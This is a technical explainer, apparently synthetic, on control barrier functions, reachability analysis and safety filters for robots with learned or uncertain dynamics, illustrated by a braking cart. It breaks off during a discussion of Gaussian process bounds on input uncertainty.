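# Barrier and reachability guarantees with learned dynamics, uncertainty and several agents

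## Barrier functions, reachability and what their guarantees assume

Control barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability are two methods from control theory for proving that a controlled machine, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm, will never enter a dangerous state. A control barrier function (CBF) gives an inequality that a computer can check for each command before sending it to the motors. Reachability analysis is mostly done in advance. It computes, for every state the machine might be in, how close to failure the machine will come under the best possible control. Engineers usually use either result in a safety filter, which passes a proposed action when it is safe and otherwise changes or replaces it. The proof holds whether the proposed action comes from a human pilot, a hand-tuned controller or a neural network.

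In their classical form, both methods assume an exact model, exact knowledge of the state, and surroundings that behave as the model predicts. Many researchers are now studying how much of the proofs still holds when the model is learned from data, the sensors are imperfect, or other agents share the space.

### States, inputs and sets that a machine never leaves

The state of a system, written s, is a list of numbers that suffices to predict what the system will do next under a given input. For a car it might hold position, heading and speed. The input u collects the quantities that a controller can set, within the limits of the actuators (motors, brakes, steering). The dynamics are the rule that gives the change of the state from the present state and the input. Most barrier theory treats control-affine dynamics,

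ds/dt = f₀(s) + g(s)u,

where f₀ describes how the system drifts with zero input and g(s) describes how strongly the input acts in state s. Doubling the input doubles its effect. Many robot models have this form, and it keeps the computations below cheap.

A cart that rolls toward a wall is enough to show most of the theory. Its state consists of the distance p to the wall and the closing speed v, positive when the cart approaches. The input is a braking command u between −6 and 6 m/s², where negative values speed the cart up toward the wall. The dynamics are

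dp/dt = −v and dv/dt = −u + d.

The term d is the residual, the difference between the true dynamics and the model. The nominal model sets d = 0.

The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter, here all those with p < 0. A state outside this set can still be unsafe. When the cart is 5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 12 m/s, it has not yet crashed, but its shortest stopping distance is v²/(2·6) = 12 m, so no command can prevent the crash. Derajić (2026) works through the same braking problem in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* and identifies such states with the "inevitable collision states" of robotics.

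A proof of safety requires a set that the system cannot leave. A set is forward invariant under a given controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays there for all later time. It is controlled invariant if some choice of admissible inputs can achieve this. A safe set is a controlled-invariant set that contains no failure state. Safe sets are often easy to find. For example, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter* that the collision-free states of a robot at rest in a static room form a safe set, because the robot can stay there by never moving. But finding a large safe set is difficult. The largest, called the maximal safe set, contains every state from which failure is still avoidable. For the cart, these are the states with p at least v²/12 when it approaches, and with p at least zero when it stands still or moves away.

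### The barrier condition

A function h of the state can describe a safe set by its sign: h ≥ 0 inside, h = 0 on the boundary, h < 0 outside. For the approaching cart the natural choice is the distance that full braking would leave over,

h = p − v²/(2·6).

When the cart moves away, h is p. Since trajectories are continuous, the state can leave the set only by crossing the boundary. Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 that, for a smooth h whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, the set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every boundary point.

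Nagumo's theorem leaves the interior of the set unregulated, which is awkward for a controller that must brake before the boundary rather than on it. Early definitions of a CBF went to the other extreme and required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere in the set. On the cart the cost of that is easy to see. Differentiating h along the dynamics gives

dh/dt = v(u/6 − 1),

which is nonnegative for an approaching cart only if u = 6. The old condition would therefore force full braking even with a kilometre to spare. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, relaxed it to the form now in general use. A function h is a control barrier function if at each state some allowed input u satisfies

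dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly. As h shrinks the permitted rate of decrease shrinks too, and at h = 0 it reaches zero, so that Nagumo's condition holds there.

A comparison argument shows why the state then stays in the set. The solution of dy/dt = −α(y) with y(0) = h(0) ≥ 0 decreases toward zero but never crosses it. At the same value, h can fall no faster than y, so h stays at or above y. If α(h) = h, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−t). Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert (2025), in *Viscosity CBFs*, regard this limit on how fast the state can approach the boundary as the real advantage of CBFs, since Nagumo's theorem already suffices for invariance alone.

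The theorem also has technical conditions. The version in *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) requires that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary and that the controller be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output cannot change arbitrarily fast as the state changes. A CBF can exist even when no such controller does. Hirsch and colleagues give a counterexample with the system dx/dt = u, where the only inputs are −1 and +1 and h = 1 − x². At every state, at least one of the two inputs satisfies the CBF condition. But a continuous controller cannot jump between them, so it must always apply the same input, and either choice eventually drives x out of the set.

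Definitions also differ on whether the inequality must hold outside the safe set. Where it does, a system that noise has pushed out of the set returns to it, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues count as a practical benefit. The cart's h is a CBF on the safe set only, because once h is negative, full braking can stop h from falling further but cannot raise it while the cart is still approaching.

The definition gives no method for finding h. One method in the 2019 survey starts from a backup policy, a controller held in reserve to bring the system to a safe state, for example by braking hard or swerving. For each state, one simulates the backup policy and sets h to the smallest margin along the resulting path. With full braking as the backup policy and distance as the margin, this gives exactly p − v²/12. The method works under mild smoothness conditions, and by construction the brakes can satisfy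 the resulting inequality. For more complicated machines, the simulation and its gradient require a lot of computation.

### Choosing the nearest safe input

For control-affine dynamics dh/dt is linear in u, so the barrier condition cuts the space of inputs with a flat boundary. The filter then solves, at each control step, a quadratic program (QP), an optimisation with a squared-distance objective and linear constraints:

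minimise |u − u_des|² over the allowed inputs u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here u_des is the proposed input. The filter passes it unchanged if it satisfies the constraint and otherwise applies the nearest input that does. Standard solvers can find this input fast enough for real-time control.

For the cart with α(h) = h, the program reduces to one constraint, v(u/6 − 1) ≥ −h, or u ≥ 6(1 − h/v). Suppose the cart is 20 m from the wall at 12 m/s. It needs 12 m to stop, so h = 8 m, and the filter requires u ≥ 2 m/s². A proposal to brake at 3 m/s² passes unchanged, while the filter replaces a proposal to coast or accelerate with braking at 2 m/s². If later proposals also brake too little, the filter lets h decay as 8e^(−t), which leaves about 2.9 m after one second. The braking command reaches about 4 m/s² by then, peaks below 5 m/s² roughly a second later, and falls toward zero as the cart slows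 near the wall.

The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. For a cart that coasts at 12 m/s, the filter with α(h) = h first intervenes at 24 m. With α(h) = 4h, it first intervenes at 15 m and then brakes more abruptly. Both versions keep the cart in the same safe set under the nominal model.

The program can also have no solution. Even if each constraint can be satisfied alone, there may be no input that satisfies them all. A single constraint may also require more than the actuators can provide, if nobody checked h against their limits. Implementations commonly add a heavily penalized slack variable that permits violations, so that the solver always returns a solution. Derajić notes that the invariance guarantee applies only while the slack is zero, and that a quadratic penalty of finite weight generally leaves some slack whenever the constraint is active.

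The simpler choice h = p does not work on the cart, because dp/dt = −v contains no u. The brakes affect distance only through its second derivative. The number of differentiations needed before the input appears is called the relative degree, which is two here. A high-order CBF handles this with a sequence of conditions. The compact form in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) defines h₂ = dh/dt + α(h) and imposes a barrier condition on h₂, repeating the step for higher relative degrees. Linear choices of α give the special case of exponential CBFs. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, proved that a Lipschitz controller satisfying the last inequality keeps the state in the intersection of the sets defined at each stage, provided it starts there. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also explicitly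 limits invariance to that intersection, which can be smaller than the set h ≥ 0. For the cart with α(h) = h at both stages, h₂ = p − v and the filter requires u ≥ 2v − p. At 20 m and 12 m/s that is 4 m/s², twice the earlier figure. At 12 m and 12 m/s it is 12 m/s², which the brakes cannot supply, although full braking would still just stop the cart at the wall. Xiao and Belta address such conflicts with input limits by scaling the α functions.

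### The value function

Reachability analysis computes the maximal safe set. Let l(s) be a margin function, positive outside the failure set and negative inside it; for the cart, l is the distance p. The smallest value of l along a trajectory measures how close that trajectory comes to failure. The value function V(s) is the largest such minimum that any control strategy can achieve starting from s. If V(s) ≥ 0, some strategy avoids failure forever, and if V(s) < 0, none does, so the set where V ≥ 0 is the maximal safe set.

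In discrete time, with f(s,a) for the state one step after taking action a in state s, the value function satisfies a Bellman equation, a recursion that expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s,a)) }.

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin from the next state on, with the controller picking the action that leads to the best next state. A computer solves the equation by starting with V = l everywhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. After k rounds, V accounts for k steps into the future.

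The cart illustrates one step of the recursion, starting from p = 20 m and v = 12 m/s with a time step of one second. Full braking takes the cart to 11 m and 6 m/s, a state with value 8 because the cart needs another 3 m to stop. Coasting takes it to 8 m and 12 m/s, a state with value −4. The best action therefore gives 8, the present margin is 20, and V is the smaller of the two, so V = 8.

That is also the value of h. In continuous time the recursion turns into a partial differential equation of Hamilton-Jacobi type, from which the method takes its name:

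min{ l − V, max over u of dV/dt } = 0.

For an approaching cart, the formula p − v²/12 satisfies it because l − V is the braking distance, which is positive, and full braking keeps dV/dt at zero. When the cart moves away, V equals p, so l − V is zero instead. The cart's h is therefore both a control barrier function and the value function.

The coincidence partly holds in general. At every point in the maximal safe set, some input keeps V from falling, so V satisfies the CBF inequality for any α wherever it has a gradient. But value functions often have kinks. For example, a car heading straight for a pillar may escape equally well to the left or right, and V has no gradient along the line where the preferred side changes. Derajić therefore calls the value function only a CBF candidate. Hirsch and colleagues resolve much of this problem with "viscosity" CBFs, which need not be differentiable.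 At a kink, they test the inequality on every smooth function that touches h from above at that point. They prove that the functions that pass are exactly the continuous functions that certify both invariance and a bound on the speed of approach to the boundary, and that these are also the value functions of a suitably modified reachability problem.

### A disturbance as an opponent

The same recursion can absorb influences that nobody controls. Let D be a set of possible disturbances d, such as gusts of wind, the effects of motor wear or errors in the model. The equation becomes

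V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of min over d in D of V(f(s,a,d)) }.

This is a game in which one player chooses a to keep the margin large and the opponent chooses d to make it small. Hsu and colleagues trace the idea to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. The opponent chooses second, so d can depend on the action just taken but not on later ones. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since a real disturbance such as wind does not react to actions. A strategy that keeps the system safe against this opponent also keeps it safe against any less informed one.

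If V(s) ≥ 0 in the game, a strategy exists that avoids failure for every sequence of disturbances in D. The guarantee does not cover disturbances outside D. For the cart, the worst disturbance is easy to guess. It is the strongest push toward the wall that D permits, applied for as long as the cart approaches. In more complex systems, the worst disturbance can change direction from state to state, and the computation has to find it.

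### Filters compared, and the price of the grid

A value function V defines a safety filter directly. At each step the filter predicts the next state, passes the proposed action if V would remain nonnegative there under the worst disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the best safe action. No correct filter interferes less, but this one intervenes more abruptly than the QP. For example, it would let a cart coast at 12 m/s until the 12 m mark and then brake at the full 6 m/s². If the proposed actions keep pushing toward the boundary, the filter can also switch rapidly between passing and replacing them, which is called chattering.

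In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues compared safety filters on a simulated inverted pendulum, a 2 kg mass on a 1 m rod with a motor limited to 3 N·m. The limits were 0.3 rad of tilt and 0.6 rad/s of angular speed, and for six seconds the proposed input alternated between full torque in each direction. A switching filter built on a standard linear controller respected the limits but chattered and confined the pendulum to a small region. The reachability filter protected a larger set and intervened less. A CBF filter with a hand-picked quadratic h removed the chatter, but its safe set was notably smaller than the one found by reachability. The pendulum has only two state variables, so this comparison shows reachability under favourable conditions.

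The usual solver lays a grid over the state space and stores a value of V at each point, which becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. For the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues used 101 by 201 points, about 20,000 in all, and the computation took roughly a minute on a laptop. With 100 points along each axis, a system with two state variables needs ten thousand points, one with six needs a trillion, and a drone with twelve needs 10²⁴. At four bytes per value, storing V once for the six-variable system takes four terabytes, and each round of the recursion has to visit every point and search over the inputs there. This exponential growth, known as the curse of dimensionality, limits grid methods to about five or six state variables according to Derajić, and to no more than six according to Hsu and colleagues. Each solution also holds only for the obstacles included in it,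 so a newly observed obstacle requires a new computation. Researchers have responded by splitting systems into smaller parts, reusing earlier solutions as starting points and training neural networks to approximate V.

### The premises of the proof

Each of these theorems guarantees that a system starting in the safe set never reaches the failure set if certain premises hold. Hsu and colleagues object to the common complaint that such work pursues "absolute safety", and compare the premises to a self-driving car's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it must function correctly. How useful a guarantee is depends on whether its premises hold where the system operates.

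The guarantee requires a correct model. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of the modelled 6 m/s², the cart's stopping distance at 12 m/s is 14.4 m instead of 12 m. The controller must know the true state, because if a sensor overstates the distance by a metre, the computed h is also a metre too large. The response must be immediate, because at 12 m/s the cart travels 1.2 m during a delay of a tenth of a second before braking begins. The actuators must be strong enough to supply an input that satisfies the constraint at every state in the safe set. Nearby people and objects must behave as the model assumes, which is much easier to assume of a wall than of a car that might reverse. Finally, the certificate must be correct, which means that h satisfies its inequality throughout the safe set and that the safe set contains no failure state. A coarse grid or a poorly trained network can produce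 a certificate that violates either requirement without any outward sign.

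## Learned dynamics with a bounded error

No engineer has an exact model of a real machine. Brakes wear out, and a drone with a parcel flies differently from an empty one. A common remedy keeps the physical model and adds a correction fitted to data. The true dynamics are then

ds/dt = f₀(s) + g(s)u + d(s),

where the first two terms form the nominal model and d is the residual. A regression or a neural network supplies an estimate d̂ of the residual, so the learned model is f₀ + gu + d̂. A proof of safety also needs a limit on the error that the estimate leaves over. The simplest is a number ε such that

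‖d(s) − d̂(s)‖ ≤ ε at every state s that the system may visit.

Without a learned correction, d̂ is zero and ε bounds the residual itself. Many practical filters have no such bound. Wabersich and colleagues describe designs in which engineers fit a model and then shrink the permitted region, tuning the factor by hand until the machine stays within its limits.

### Average error and worst-case error

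Machine learning researchers usually report test error, an average over samples held back from training. The bound ε is a maximum, which can be much larger than the average. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function with a single input. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. An error that large at a single state on the cart's path could be enough to make it hit the wall. Test data from ordinary driving also contain few states near the edge of the safe set, where the filter has to act.

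Collecting more data does not easily close the gap. Berner and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed to guarantee a given worst-case error for every function a network of a given design can represent grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 15 inputs, seven layers, weights of at most 2 and a tolerance of about 0.001, the number of samples exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Choosing the sample points cleverly does not help. The theorem assumes no other knowledge of the function, and far fewer samples suffice for some narrower classes, such as sparse polynomials. A usable ε therefore depends partly on prior knowledge of the residual.

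### The barrier condition with a margin

Given ε, the change to the barrier condition takes one line. Along the true dynamics,

dh/dt = ∇h·(f₀ + gu + d̂) + ∇h·(d − d̂),

and the last term can be no lower than −‖∇h‖ε, which it reaches when the error points straight down the slope of h. The robust CBF condition subtracts that worst case in advance:

∇h·(f₀ + gu + d̂) − ‖∇h‖ε ≥ −α(h).

Any input that satisfies this constraint also satisfies the original condition for the true dynamics. The constraint remains linear in u, so the filter is still a quadratic program.

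Suppose that the cart has no learned correction and that |d| ≤ 1.5 m/s², perhaps because the floor slopes by an unknown amount. The residual acts only on the speed, since dp/dt = −v is exact, so the margin can be the smaller quantity 1.5v/6 instead of the full ‖∇h‖ε. With the old barrier h = p − v²/12 and α(h) = h, the filter requires

u ≥ 7.5 − 6h/v.

On the boundary, where h = 0, the required braking is 7.5 m/s², but the brakes can supply only 6 m/s². At 12 m/s, the filter has no solution at distances below 15 m.

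The fault lies in the barrier. When the residual pushes toward the wall at 1.5 m/s², full braking slows the cart at only 4.5 m/s², so from 12 m/s it needs 16 m to stop. The old safe set includes states at 12 m, from which the brakes cannot prevent a crash in the worst case. Recomputing the barrier with the braking that is certain to be available gives

h = p − v²/(2·4.5),

and the robust condition becomes u ≥ 6 − 4.5h/v. That is exactly 6 m/s² on the new boundary, so the filter is feasible throughout the new safe set. The table gives the minimum braking command, in m/s², for a cart moving at 12 m/s.

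| Distance to wall | Old barrier, no margin | Old barrier with margin | Recomputed barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 20 m | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 16 m | 4 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 12 m | 6 | 7.5 | outside the safe set |

With the margin alone, the filter is too lenient early on and impossible to satisfy later. At 16 m it accepts braking at 5.5 m/s², when only full braking is certain to stop the cart in time. Changing α changes where the filter intervenes, but at h = 0 it still requires 7.5 m/s². *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that, across the field, tuning parameters cannot fully eliminate infeasibility when constraints conflict with actuator limits, which is why researchers began to redesign the barriers themselves.

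A feasible barrier can still be very conservative. The required distance from 12 m/s is 144/(2(6 − ε)) m. This is 24 m for ε = 3 m/s² and 72 m for ε = 5 m/s², and no finite distance is enough for ε = 6 m/s².

### The residual as the opponent

Reachability analysis finds the new barrier without a guess. The disturbance set D now contains every residual within the bound, and the opponent in the game picks the worst. For example, one step of the recursion starts from 20 m and 12 m/s, with a time step of one second. Under full braking and d = 1.5, the cart reaches 10.25 m at 7.5 m/s and needs another 6.25 m to stop, so the value there is 4. With d = −1.5 the value would be 9.5. The opponent therefore chooses 1.5, and V at the starting state is 4, compared with 8 under the nominal model. In continuous time, the value function for an approaching cart is p − v²/9, the same as the recomputed barrier.

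Akametalu and colleagues proposed in 2014 to construct D from flight data. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) developed this into a method that works with any learning controller. The computer calculates the residual, which is the difference between observed and predicted acceleration. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an interval of plausible residuals at each state, and solves the game with those intervals as D. The learning controller acts freely where V is positive, and elsewhere the computer replaces its command with the safest action. The computer repeats the calculation as data accumulate.

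Tightening the bound is harmless if the new bound is true, because a set that is safe against a large D is also safe against any smaller one. Widening the bound is riskier. If the cart's engineers believe that |d| ≤ 0.5, they count 14 m at 12 m/s as safe, since the cart needs about 13.1 m to stop. If they correct the bound to 1.5 while the cart is in that state, the required distance rises to 16 m and no braking command can restore the guarantee.

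Fisac and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem on a real quadrotor that had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. The first safe set assumed a residual of at most 1.5 m/s² in either direction. This set was enough for a controller that started with all its weights at zero and immediately let the drone fall. The filter commanded full thrust near the floor, and within about a minute the controller had learned to roughly follow its reference.

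In a second flight, the computer replaced the bound after 10 seconds of data and solved the game again in about two seconds. The new safe set was too large, and the measured residuals repeatedly came close to the edge of the new bound. Whenever recent measurements cast doubt on the bound at the current state, a separate check switched to the safe controller, which moved the drone away from the floor. A bound fitted to 20 seconds of data then produced a safe set between the first two in size.

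The check mattered more when the researchers switched on a fan near the floor. The initial bound of 2 m/s² covered the drone's ordinary model error. With the fan on, the drone repeatedly struck the ground without the check but stayed out of the airflow with it. The version they flew guarantees only that V is unlikely to fall at the current state, which is weaker than a guarantee for the whole flight. They also proved that the bound only needs to hold along one complete surface of constant, nonnegative V, because a trajectory that starts inside must cross that surface to escape.

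The two-second update was possible because the vertical model has only two state variables. Wabersich and colleagues report a later simulation with the quadrotor's full ten-dimensional dynamics, in which each update took 206.6 seconds on average, even with several techniques to speed up the calculation.

### Safety without a margin

A filter that ignores the error can still limit how far the system leaves the safe set. Suppose the error can lower dh/dt by at most e. A controller that satisfies the nominal barrier condition then achieves dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − e. With α(h) = h, extended to negative values, the right-hand side is zero at h = −e, so the system may leave the safe set but stays in the larger set h ≥ −e. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, define input-to-state safety as the forward invariance of a larger set that shrinks back to the original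 as the disturbance goes to zero.

The property depends on the limit e, which does not always exist. Kolathaya and Ames give the example dx/dt = −x + x²u with the requirement x ≤ 2. The controller u = 0 is safe because x then moves toward zero. But if a disturbance adds 1 to the input at x = 2, x grows without bound, because the factor x² amplifies the disturbance more as x increases. They add a term to the controller that pushes harder where the input has more influence on h. With u = −x², the same disturbance can carry x no further than 2.25.

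Adding more braking makes the extra set smaller and the control more aggressive. In *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021) simulated a system with the cart's equations, a different barrier and a disturbance that swung between −3 and 3. One extra unit of braking limited the excursion to h ≥ −2.25. Ten extra units tightened the limit to h ≥ −0.225 but held the system well inside the safe set even when it was in no danger. Their tunable version concentrates the extra braking near the boundary.

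Whether the larger set is acceptable depends on which states it contains. Wabersich and colleagues describe an experiment in which a Segway robot under a nominal filter slightly exceeded its limits on tilt and tilt rate. This may do no harm if the limits already include some slack. For the cart at 12 m/s, e is 1.5·12/6 = 3 m, and the set h ≥ −3 includes positions up to 3 m behind the wall, so the filter would have to treat the wall as 3 m closer than it is.

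The cart also violates a premise of the argument, because the nominal filter requires more than 6 m/s² of braking once h is negative. A cart that starts on the old boundary, 12 m away at 12 m/s, needs 16 m to stop against the worst residual, so without a wall h would fall to −4. Even from 20 m, a coasting cart under the nominal filter hits the wall at almost 4 m/s, whereas full braking from the start would have stopped it 4 m short.

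### Residuals of known form

Adaptive CBFs reduce the error while the machine runs. They assume the residual has the form d(s) = Y(s)θ, where Y is a known function of the state and θ is a short list of unknown constants, such as a payload's mass or a drag coefficient. *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2022) states the assumptions, including that θ does not change and lies in a known bounded set. For a cart on a steady slope, θ is one number between −1.5 and 1.5. If measurements narrow the range to between 0.9 and 1.1, the stopping distance from 12 m/s falls from 16 m to 14.7 m.

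The estimate need not converge to the true θ for the method to be safe. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) already proved safety without convergence, but its condition also kept the state from approaching the boundary, much like the earliest barrier definitions. *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez and Slotine, 2022) constructs a barrier for each possible θ and uses the one that matches the current estimate. This approach would also suit the cart, whose stopping distance depends on θ. Switching between barriers can itself break invariance, so Lopez and Slotine adjust the speed of adaptation to prevent this.

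Actuator limits need separate treatment. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, Ames and colleagues (2026) combine a backup policy with parameter estimates that have proven error bounds. The filter simulates the backup policy on the estimated model and tightens its constraints to allow for how parameter errors could change the predicted path. The paper proves safety under actuator limits, even when the unknown parameters affect actuator strength, as with worn brakes.

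These guarantees can fail if the assumed form of the uncertainty is wrong. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot whose reference path ran through a spherical obstacle, so that the filter had to intervene constantly. An unmodelled force pulled the robot toward the centre or pushed it away, in proportion to its position. A carefully tuned adaptive CBF that was given this form kept the robot out of the obstacle when the coefficient was constant. When the coefficient varied over time, the robot spent 42.5% of the run inside the obstacle. With a robust filter that did not adapt, the robot never entered the obstacle but stayed 1.59 m away on average, compared with 0.04 m when there was no unmodelled force.

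### Where the bound comes from

Even the raw data for ε contain errors. Sensors rarely measure the residual directly, so engineers compute it from the rate of change of the state. If two speed readings 0.01 s apart are each off by up to 0.01 m/s, the cart's computed acceleration can be off by 2 m/s², which is more than the whole residual in the example. Smoothing can reduce this error, but it also removes rapid changes that may be real. In Segway data that Wabersich and colleagues analysed, smoother curves roughly halved the accumulated error in the derivative but followed the recorded states less closely.

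A deterministic bound between data points needs an assumption about how quickly the error can vary, usually a Lipschitz constant L. The errors at two states a distance r apart then differ by at most Lr. Suppose that the cart's learned model is exact at every sample, and that a change of up to 1 m in position and 1 m/s in speed alters the error by at most 1 m/s². Covering distances up to 20 m and speeds up to 12 m/s then takes 240 evenly spaced samples for ε = 0.5 and 6,000 for ε = 0.1. Halving ε or doubling L multiplies the number of samples by four for the cart and by 4,096 for a drone with twelve state variables. A finite set of samples can show that a proposed L is too small but not that it is large enough, because a patch of ice may lie between two of them.

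Gaussian processes and conformal prediction replace the certain bound with one that holds at a stated probability, though Lipschitz constants can return even there. Pan and colleagues derive a bound on the residual error from the accuracy of predicted states:

½(L_t l_t + L_h l_h) + (L_h + 2)q.

Here q bounds the prediction error with a chosen probability, L_t and L_h are the Lipschitz constants of the true and the learned residual, and l_t and l_h are those of the true and the predicted trajectory. Better predictions reduce q but do not change the first term. With the time-varying force, a filter using this bound kept the robot 2.62 m from the obstacle on average, farther than the robust filter that learned no correction. An approximate bound, which used estimated accelerations and avoided the Lipschitz term, reduced the distance to 0.36 m with no collisions in ten runs, but its validity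 depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

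## Gaussian process models and the confidence bounds they supply

A single error bound ε ignores where the data lie. If engineers have measured the cart a hundred times at 10 m/s and never at 3 m/s, the filter should need less margin at 10 m/s. Gaussian process regression, which Fisac and colleagues used on their quadrotor, provides a bound that varies in this way. It gives an estimate μ(s) of the residual and a deviation σ(s) that grows with the distance from the data. A factor β turns the two into an interval:

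|d(s) − μ(s)| ≤ βσ(s).

Computing μ and σ is routine. Choosing a β that makes the inequality true requires an assumption about d that engineers can rarely check.

### From measurements to μ and σ

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of states have a joint normal distribution. The kernel k(s,s′) is the covariance between the values at two states. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

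k(s,s′) = A² exp(−|s − s′|²/(2ℓ²)),

where the amplitude A is the typical size of the function and the length scale ℓ is the distance over which its values stay similar. Before any data arrive, the mean is usually set to zero and the deviation is A.

Suppose that N measurements y₁, …, y_N of the residual contain noise of variance σₙ². Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the measured states, and k(s) the list of kernel values between s and each of them. Conditioning the joint normal distribution on the data gives

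μ(s) = k(s)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y,

σ²(s) = k(s,s) − k(s)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k(s).

The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at A², and further measurements can only lower it.

For example, suppose that the cart's residual depends only on speed, with A = 1 m/s², ℓ = 4 m/s and σₙ = 0.2 m/s². A single measurement at 10 m/s shows a push of 0.8 m/s² toward the wall. The formulas then give:

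| Speed (m/s) | μ (m/s²) | σ (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

For a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the measurements were taken but not on their values. If a wheel begins to slip at 11 m/s and the residual jumps, σ at 12 m/s is still 0.50. Using this kernel means assuming that such jumps do not happen.

Exact Gaussian process regression takes time proportional to N³, where N is the number of data points. In *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026) replace the kernel with a fixed number of sine and cosine terms, so the computation needed for an update no longer grows with the amount of data. They prove a confidence interval for the approximate model that includes its approximation error. On a simulated pendulum, their controller explored about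 as well as one using the exact model.

### Two readings of the interval

The Bayesian reading treats d as a random draw from the Gaussian process. Given the data, its value at any one state lies within 2σ of μ with about 95% probability. A filter needs the interval to hold at every state it visits, which takes a larger multiple β of σ. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (Leung and Paré, 2025) uses β = √(2 ln(1/η)) for a failure probability η at one state, which gives 2.45 for 5%. Dividing the same 5% among 1,000 grid states raises β to 4.45, and a continuity argument is still needed for the states between them. The resulting probability applies to a population of machines whose residuals follow the prior, so it gives no assurance about a particular cart whose residual is very unlikely under that prior.

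In the frequentist reading, d is one fixed, unknown function and only the measurement noise is random. The data alone cannot rule out a spike between two measurements, so the theorem needs a limit on how large and irregular d can be. The usual limit is on its norm in the kernel's function space, known as a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space contains weighted sums of kernels, f(s) = Σ cᵢk(s,sᵢ), and their limits. For such a sum,

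‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼk(sᵢ,sⱼ).

With A = 1, a single kernel-shaped bump of height 2 has norm 2. Moving bumps of alternating sign closer together while keeping their height the same raises the norm, so the norm measures both size and roughness.

Suppose that ‖d‖ ≤ B and that the noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter R, meaning roughly that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with deviation R. In the form that Jagdt and colleagues give for the exact model, the interval then holds with

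β = B + (R/σₙ)√(2 ln(√det(I + K/σₙ²)/δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every state and after every measurement. This guarantee applies to the particular cart, so if engineers repeated the whole data collection on it many times, the intervals would contain d everywhere in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the repetitions. When the intervals contain d everywhere, a filter that always finds a valid input keeps the cart safe for the entire run, so the failure probability does not accumulate from step to step.

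For the single measurement above, with R = 0.2 m/s² and δ = 0.01, the noise term alone is 3.5, so the formula gives a β above 3.5 however small B is.

### The interval in the filter

In the robust CBF condition, μ replaces the estimate d̂ and βσ replaces the error bound ε, so the margin becomes ‖∇h‖βσ. Neither μ nor σ depends on u here, so the filter remains a quadratic program. The barrier must again be based on the braking that is certain to be available, which now varies with speed. The cart's stopping distance from 12 m/s is the integral of v/(6 − μ(v) − βσ(v)) over speeds from 0 to 12 m/s. With β = 3 and no data, this distance is 24 m. The single measurement at 10 m/s shortens it to about 19.5 m, even though the measured disturbance pushes the cart toward the wall. Measurements at low speed would shorten it further, since the cart passes through those speeds before it stops.

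Now suppose more measurements have brought μ to zero and σ to 0.5 m/s² at every speed up to 12 m/s. With β = 3, ε is again 1.5 m/s² and the cart needs 16 m to stop. If the valid value of β is 5, ε is 2.5 m/s² and the cart needs 20.6 m.

A start at 20 m is then unsafe, although the filter certifies it with a 4 m margin. With a residual of 2.5 m/s², even full braking from the start ends in a collision at 2 m/s. With α(h) = h, the filter initially requires only 4.5 m/s² of braking. If the proposed commands never brake harder than the filter requires, the cart hits the wall at a little over 4 m/s.

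### When the effect of the input is uncertain

Worn brakes or an unknown load change how strongly a command acts. The error in the predicted dh/dt then has one part that does not depend on u and another that is proportional to u. In *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021) learn this error directly. They compute how fast h changed between two measurements, subtract the nominal prediction and fit a Gaussian process to the difference. The regression predicts only one number per state and input, however many state variables the machine has.

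Their kernel preserves the linear dependence on u, so the mean is linear in u and the variance is quadratic. The barrier condition becomes

‖Qu + r‖ ≤ wu + c.

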